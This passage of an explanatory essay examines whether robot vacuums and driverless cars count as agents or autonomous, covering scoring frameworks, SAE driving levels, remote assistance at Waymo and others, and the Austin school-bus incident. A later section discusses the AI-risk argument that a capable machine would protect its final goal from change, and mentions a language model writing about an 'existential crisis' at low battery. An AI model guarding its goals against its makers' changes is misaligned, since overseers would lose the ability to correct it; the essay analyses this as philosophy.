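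All three are agents on Dung's account, because it requires only minimal goal-directedness, which he defines as Dennett does, by whether attributing goals to a system is useful. The system doesn't need to have a stake in the outcome. Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, since an account that ruled them out couldn't describe the differences between artificial systems. That is a good reason to have a vocabulary for comparing machines, but it won't persuade someone who thinks none of those differences amounts to agency.

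*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions to help regulators match safeguards to the kind of system. Waymo's car is one of the examples.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

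Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the car 4 for autonomy because it can do the whole task in certain circumstances, with some human oversight. They give it a low score for generality because it can only drive. Their efficacy score depends on how much a system can change and where it acts, so a system with limited effects gets 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world. A vacuum would get about 3 for efficacy, one less than the car. Dung also has a dimension called efficacy, but it measures independence from human help, so it could put the two machines in the opposite order.

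Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the systems by judgement, and they call for further work on how to measure the dimensions. They gave the car a 4 for goal complexity because it balances safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and following traffic rules. A car can score 4 and still balance these goals badly, as the cars that drove past school buses showed. Since they don't require mental states like ours, a high score doesn't show whether any of the goals matter to the car.

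Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, treats being an agent as a matter of degree above a minimum threshold. To meet the threshold, a system needs a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, goals that it pursues by planning several steps, and a stored representation of its surroundings that it keeps up to date. These requirements exclude the bump-and-turn vacuum and probably include the mapping vacuum and the car. Bent explicitly allows the goals to come from outside the system. She uses the word "agenticness" instead of "agency", which she thinks carries too much philosophical weight.

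Other graded accounts base their levels on animals and children. In a 2022 book on the evolution of agency, the psychologist Michael Tomasello distinguishes goal-directed agents such as lizards, intentional agents such as squirrels, rational agents such as great apes, and humans, who can also share goals and norms. In his account, squirrels, unlike lizards, can compare possible actions before choosing one. A self-driving car's planner does something similar when it scores several paths past a van, but this similarity doesn't give the car a squirrel's other abilities.

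Longin takes his middle level from research on how young children and primates keep track of what others believe. One of its principles is that an agent that has registered an object in one place will act as if the object were still there. The vacuum that drives to its dock's old position meets this principle. Another principle is that the agent links the movements of others to their goals. The vacuum doesn't do this, but a car that predicts where a cyclist is heading comes closer.

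### A language model in a vacuum's body

We can test how much these accounts differ by changing a robot's planner while keeping its body. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on practical tasks, put language models in charge of a robot vacuum. Its test, Butter-Bench, includes errands such as delivering butter to someone who may have moved to another room. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the robot averaged 95%. The models had particular trouble with planning movements in several steps and with social understanding. Later models may do much better.

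Even a model that completed every errand would raise some of the robot's scores more than others. The robot could take on a wider range of tasks and break an unfamiliar request into steps, so its generality and goal complexity would rise on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. It might also do better on Dung's planning dimension, and it could at least produce sentences that assess its own reasons. Its efficacy would change much less, because a vacuum with no arm still can't pick up the butter.

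Very little would change for Barandiaran and colleagues, because the robot would still not produce or repair itself, and it would still survive a flat battery. During one Butter-Bench run, a model whose robot was low on charge and couldn't dock wrote at length about an existential crisis. This text is weak evidence that the model had anything at stake, because language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of stories about machines running out of power. A simple vacuum in the same situation stops without producing any text, and the consequences for the hardware are the same.

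### Agency under supervision

Someone could accept that a car's goals come from people and still count it as an agent. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, does this by asking what functions a system can perform within a limited domain such as traffic. He distinguishes:

- basic agency, which is pursuing goals on the basis of representations of the surroundings;
- principled agency, which is doing so within rules;
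- supervised and deferential agency, which is doing so while an authority watches who can stop the agent or take over;
- responsible agency, which includes understanding criticism and defending or changing one's actions in response.

Nyholm attributes everything on this list to a self-driving car except responsible agency. The car uses a model of its surroundings to reach a destination, and it follows traffic rules. It operates under the supervision of a person inside or of the engineers who monitor its performance and update it. But it can't discuss the reasons for and against what it did.

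Nyholm compares the car to a small child to show what kind of agency is left. A child who plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is acting on her own initiative. When a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the work. The car is like the child raking leaves because a passenger chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car should drive and which rules it should follow.

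Nyholm's main concern is responsibility. If the car acted independently, it might be unclear whom to blame for a crash, because its makers couldn't fully predict what it would do. If it is the junior partner in a collaboration, the people who start, supervise and manage the work are responsible. He contrasts how two companies responded to crashes in 2016. After one of its test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to update the software. After a fatal crash involving a car on Autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was always in control. Nyholm thinks that who is most responsible depends on factors such as who can stop the car and who is best placed to monitor it.

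Supervision has become looser since Nyholm wrote. Nobody sits behind the wheel of a robotaxi, and when a girl ran out in front of a Waymo in Santa Monica, no person could have stepped in during the second or so that the car had to react. The supervision that remains is mostly slower, with engineers studying incidents and changing the software over days or months. Nyholm counts this as supervision too, but by that definition almost any product that its manufacturer updates is supervised, so knowing that a car is supervised doesn't help us judge how closely anyone controls a particular movement.

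More recently, Dias Ferreira (2026) proposed a different criterion in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI. Under this criterion, an agent is delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization to act on their behalf. Otherwise it is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside. A robotaxi would be a delegated agent, because the passenger can cancel the trip and the company can withdraw the car from service. The criterion doesn't require tracing where each goal came from, and it doesn't depend on how closely anyone is watching.

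Nyholm's comparison with the child also has a limit. After raking, the child may go back to her toys without being told to. A robotaxi that has dropped off its passenger drives to a charger, a depot or the next pickup, and the company either chose that destination or wrote the program that chooses it.

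## What autonomy means for a machine that asks for help

If autonomy means only working without help, a thermostat has more of it than a driverless car. A thermostat can run a heater for ten years without anyone touching it, while the car sometimes needs a person's advice during a trip, even though it has far more goals and ways of reaching them.

This seems odd because "autonomy" has two meanings. Operational autonomy is doing a task without human guidance along the way. Self-governance, the stricter sense that philosophers use, is setting or revising one's own goals. The thermostat has plenty of operational autonomy but no self-governance, because someone else sets the target temperature. Neither is the same as agency. A car can count as an agent on many accounts even if a passenger chose its destination and a remote operator helped it past an obstacle.

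A machine has to detect a problem before it can ask for help, so working without help isn't always a sign of ability. A thermostat with a broken heater and a vacuum with a full bin and no bin sensor both carry on without asking, because neither can detect that anything is wrong.

### Who does what at each level

The engineering standards body SAE International publishes the usual scale for grading the operational autonomy of cars in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. The scale's six levels depend on who does which part of the driving.

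| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system can't continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system share them | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

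Ordinary cruise control is Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. Cruise control that also keeps a distance from the car ahead is Level 1. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 she can stop watching but must take over when the car alerts her. At Level 4 she can go to sleep, because the system will bring the car to a safe stop if it can't keep driving.

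Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4. Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, and SAE International points out that no set of tests could conclusively verify a car's level. The level describes what the designers intend the system to do, so a car that drives badly doesn't drop to a lower level.

A machine can be at a higher level of automation without being more sophisticated. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, since they need no driver and meet no traffic. A Level 3 car has a much harder job driving on an open road in the rain.

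To compare the two, we also need to know their operational design domains, which can limit each system to certain types of road, weather, times of day, speeds and areas. One example in J3016 is a driverless truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on one route. When Waymo took its cars off the freeways in November 2026, their domain shrank but they stayed at Level 4.

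From Level 3 up, the system must detect when it is about to leave its domain. A short stretch of faded lane markings need not count as leaving if the system can follow the car ahead or use its map instead. Even a Level 5 car may meet a flooded road that no driver could cross, and would then have to pull over and wait.

J3016 leaves deciding where and when to travel out of the driving task, so a car could reach Level 5, its highest level, without ever choosing a destination.

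### The case against the word "autonomous"

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" in the 2021 edition for two main reasons. The first is that the word no longer shows whether a car relies on outside help for important functions. Robotics researchers originally used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but it gradually became a synonym for "automated". SAE International would call a car that relies on outside help for important functions "cooperative".

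By that test, whether a robotaxi is autonomous depends on the function. Waymo says its cars can pull over safely if they lose contact with the staff who advise them. If so, they are autonomous in keeping safe but sometimes cooperative in finishing a trip. This distinction fits SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), whose plain-language summary of Level 4 describes human driving as "not needed to mitigate risk".

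The second reason is that in law autonomy means self-governance, and even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves. They run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The point about commands is stronger, because if following an algorithm ruled out self-governance, people whose brains turn out to work by computation wouldn't govern themselves either.

### How a car gets advice

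A person elsewhere can help a driverless car in two ways. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, which SAE International doesn't count as automation. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice and the car's own system does all the driving. For example, a car might stop because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. Someone looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go on.

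In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for the truck company Aurora, and Markey published this letter together with the replies from Waymo, Tesla and four others. In Waymo's reply, the process has five steps:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed. The system passes the question to someone with the right training for that type of request.
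2. The car keeps driving, or waits, while the question is open. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the question itself before anyone answers.
3. Otherwise, the person looks at the scene and replies, usually within seconds. The task may be as simple as checking whether a car is clean, or it may involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The car's software checks the advice against current conditions and uses or rejects it. In one case a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
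5. The person goes back to a general pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. Not all the cars are on the road at once. Together they cover over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. At an average of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any time, or 23 for each person. These figures are from February 2026, and by November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars.

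A ratio like this rules out the idea that the staff are secretly driving the cars, but it doesn't show how often they help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or at most 106 seconds for each of 400,000 trips. If an answer takes ten seconds, they could give ten on every trip, though the true number may be far smaller.

The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. About half of the staff work in the Philippines, and a car at 40 mph travels about nine metres during the half-second round trip there. That delay would seriously handicap someone steering the car, but it matters little to someone answering a question about a parked van.

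### How much control other companies allow

Most of the companies told Markey that their staff can only advise. Tesla gives its staff the most control.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give trucks information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve choices the car proposes outside its usual limits | No |
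| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited input, which the car can override | No |
| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path or destination, and move it a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No remote driving, but a tool can move a stopped car at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |

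As a last resort, Tesla staff can drive a car remotely, as SAE International defines remote driving. They can start only when the car is stationary, so this is a way to recover a stuck car and couldn't prevent an imminent collision. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained worker prompt a car that has stopped in a fast lane to creep onto the shoulder at a fixed steering angle. Waymo said nobody had ever used it outside training.

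Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published his findings on 31 March. He criticised every company for refusing to disclose how often its staff intervene. He also found that each company sets its own limit for an acceptable delay, and that Waymo is the only one that employs remote staff overseas, many of whom don't have an American driving licence. He asked the road-safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on legislation.

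Waymo fairly objected that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve most of them alone. Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, which would show how much the cars depend on people, but Waymo treated that figure as a trade secret. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at passing obstacles, but without the totals we can't tell whether they need less help overall.

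### A wrong answer in Austin

Markey also doubted the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The NTSB gives a preliminary account of the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. There was no collision. The NTSB is still investigating.

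This happened two months after Waymo finished installing its fix for the fault that had made its cars drive past school buses. That fault involved how the cars ranked their goals, but this time the car acted on a false answer to a factual question.

The car's question is evidence of awareness. The car had detected a bus, stopped for it, and identified the one fact that determined whether it could go. If it asked because its classification was unreliable, it was monitoring its own processing, which Meertens and colleagues call metacognitive awareness. A single question can't establish this, since Waymo's cars also ask when they could confidently proceed. It would be better evidence if the cars asked more often in the kinds of scenes where their classifications are wrong.

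Whether the car should have accepted the answer depends on how confident its software was and how reliable the staff are. The table uses Bayes' rule with invented figures to show how these two factors affect the probability that the signals are active after a worker has answered "No".

| Car's estimate before the answer | If staff are right 99% of the time | If staff are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
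| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

A car whose initial estimate was 0.60 would have good reason to accept a highly reliable worker's answer, but one that started at 0.99 should stay where it is or ask somebody else. Scenes that are hard for the software may also be hard for people, so the staff's average accuracy could overstate their accuracy on these scenes. Because an error could injure a child and waiting takes only a minute or so, the car probably shouldn't drive on even at a probability of 0.08. The published account doesn't include the car's own estimate.

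Waymo's claim that its cars refuse unsafe suggestions could be true and still not cover the Austin case. An obstacle check will reject a path that leads into a cyclist, but the worker in Austin didn't suggest a path, and the lane ahead was apparently clear. To reject the worker's answer, the software would have had to treat it as evidence that could be wrong and compare it with what the cameras were still recording.

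It is not obvious who decided to pass the bus. The worker never told the car to go, but it would presumably have stayed if the worker had answered "Yes". The car's software turned the answer into a movement, and Waymo's engineers determined how much weight an answer gets. The car was a little like a driver who asks a passenger whether the road is clear and pulls out after a wrong "yes". We would normally say that the driver decided, on bad information, because she could have looked for herself. The same applies to the Waymo only if its software could have overruled the worker on this point. If it always accepts such answers, the worker in effect made the decision.

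A car can also decide on an action that it isn't allowed to take. Wheeler's *Autonomy* recounts how an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software detected her six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary. But the engineers had prevented the car from braking in emergencies because they feared that false alarms would make it behave erratically.

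Operational autonomy belongs to particular tasks, so a car can have it for some tasks and not others. The Waymo in Austin relied on a person to classify the bus's signals, but it had stopped for the bus without advice. Wheeler argues that a car that has to seek human input before it categorizes or acts "simply isn't autonomous", but this is too sweeping as a verdict on a whole car.

### Whether a machine could change its final goal

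A car that never asked for help would still drive to an address someone else gave it. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig uses self-driving cars to show that engineers and philosophers mean different things by autonomy. Engineers call a car autonomous if it can choose the right action in situations nobody planned for. They assume that its purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, is fixed. Philosophers follow Kant, for whom autonomy is the capacity to "give oneself the law". An agent with this capacity might decide for itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

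Totschnig calls this full autonomy and argues that a machine could have it, though he doesn't claim anyone could build one today. He opposes what he describes as the predominant view among writers on AI's long-term risks, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro. On that view, a machine can't rationally change its final goal, meaning the goal that all its other goals serve.

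Suppose a highly capable vacuum can rewrite its own program, and it considers replacing its final goal, a clean floor, with keeping the cat company. The floor will be clean on 350 days next year if it keeps the old goal, but on only 50 if it adopts the new one. The vacuum has to judge the change by its current goal, which makes the change a bad idea. It can still change its lesser goals, such as which room to clean first, whenever that helps keep the floor clean.

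Totschnig replies that this view rests on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values. He thinks a machine that develops a general understanding of the world and itself, as humans do, may well change its final goal in the process.

This might happen if the machine learns something that makes its goal ambiguous. Suppose the vacuum discovers bacteria. Its original goal doesn't settle whether a floor with no visible dirt but plenty of bacteria is clean. A defender of fixed goals could answer that the vacuum would only be working out what its goal had meant all along. This is plausible for bacteria, but less so if a long series of such discoveries leaves the machine doing something its makers wouldn't recognise as cleaning.

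The argument for fixed goals applies only to changes that a machine chooses by calculating their results. People often acquire new goals without calculating, like the pianist who started only because her mother insisted. So the argument gives good reason to expect a machine that plans this way to protect its goal, but it doesn't show that every capable machine would plan this way.

The vacuums and cars sold today don't help settle this dispute. A mapping vacuum doesn't protect its goal from change or consider changing it, because its program doesn't include having a different goal as an option.

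### Wheeler's conditions for strong autonomy

Wheeler starts from the idea that a machine governs itself to the extent that it controls its own behaviour. He takes three aspects of such control from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Each is a matter of degree:

- how far the machine's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour;
- how far those mechanisms arise from within it, instead of from an outside design;
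- how far it can reflect on them and change them.

If autonomy means acting on what a machine has learned from its own experience, a mapping vacuum has a surprising degree of it. Two identical vacuums in different homes store different maps, and after a month they respond differently to the same command. Waymo's cars learn far more, but mostly in training, before the software reaches the car. Two Waymos with the same software and map would probably drive the same street the same way, whatever trips they had made before.

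Boden's second aspect of autonomy involves self-organisation, where order emerges from simple local rules. In one computer simulation, birds form a flock because each one stays close to its neighbours, but not too close, and matches their speed. A bump-and-turn vacuum's coverage of a room also emerges from local rules, though its designers chose every rule. Wheeler accepts that self-organisation isn't enough for autonomy, since some chemical reactions show it.

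Neither machine gets far on the third. The Waymo in Austin may have registered that it was unsure about the bus, but that is different from examining its rule for accepting answers and replacing it with a better one, which Waymo's engineers do.

Wheeler thinks a machine could score high on all three and still not be fully autonomous, because it must also be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. This raises hard questions, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether planning a life requires consciousness, so he suggests the more manageable question of whether a machine could take on new values, desires and beliefs as it gains experience. He cites neuroscience work by Niker and colleagues, who propose that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which AI researchers have used for years.

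The step from beliefs to values needs more support. A mapping vacuum can use Bayes' rule to update its map because sensor readings are evidence about where the chairs are. It is much less clear what reading would be evidence that the vacuum should have a goal other than a clean floor. A programmer could write a rule for changing the vacuum's goals in response to its readings, but then the programmer would have decided what counts as a reason to change them.

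Self-governance is also more than having a stake in one's own survival. If self-maintenance is a source of goals, as enactivists argue, then a bacterium has goals of its own, but it can't reconsider them.

### Choosing means without choosing ends

Both machines make real choices about how to reach an end that somebody else has set.

| Choice | Mapping vacuum | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start a job | Owner, directly or through a schedule | Passenger or company |
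| Which rooms or destination | Owner | Passenger, or the company between trips |
| What counts as doing the job well | Designers | Designers, within traffic law |
| Which route to take | Vacuum | Car, sometimes with advice |
| How to get round an obstacle | Vacuum | Car, sometimes with advice |
| When to ask for help | Vacuum, by its designers' rules | Car, by its designers' rules |

A bump-and-turn vacuum chooses much less, because it has no routes to compare.

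Some choices in the lower rows can look like choices of ends. A car that loses its connection and pulls over has given up the passenger's destination, at least for the moment. A Level 4 car also won't start a trip outside its operational design domain, even if the passenger wants to go. The car is applying a limit its manufacturer set, whereas a person who refused a similar job might be exercising self-governance. The manufacturer can widen that limit overnight with a software update, and the same car will then accept the trip.
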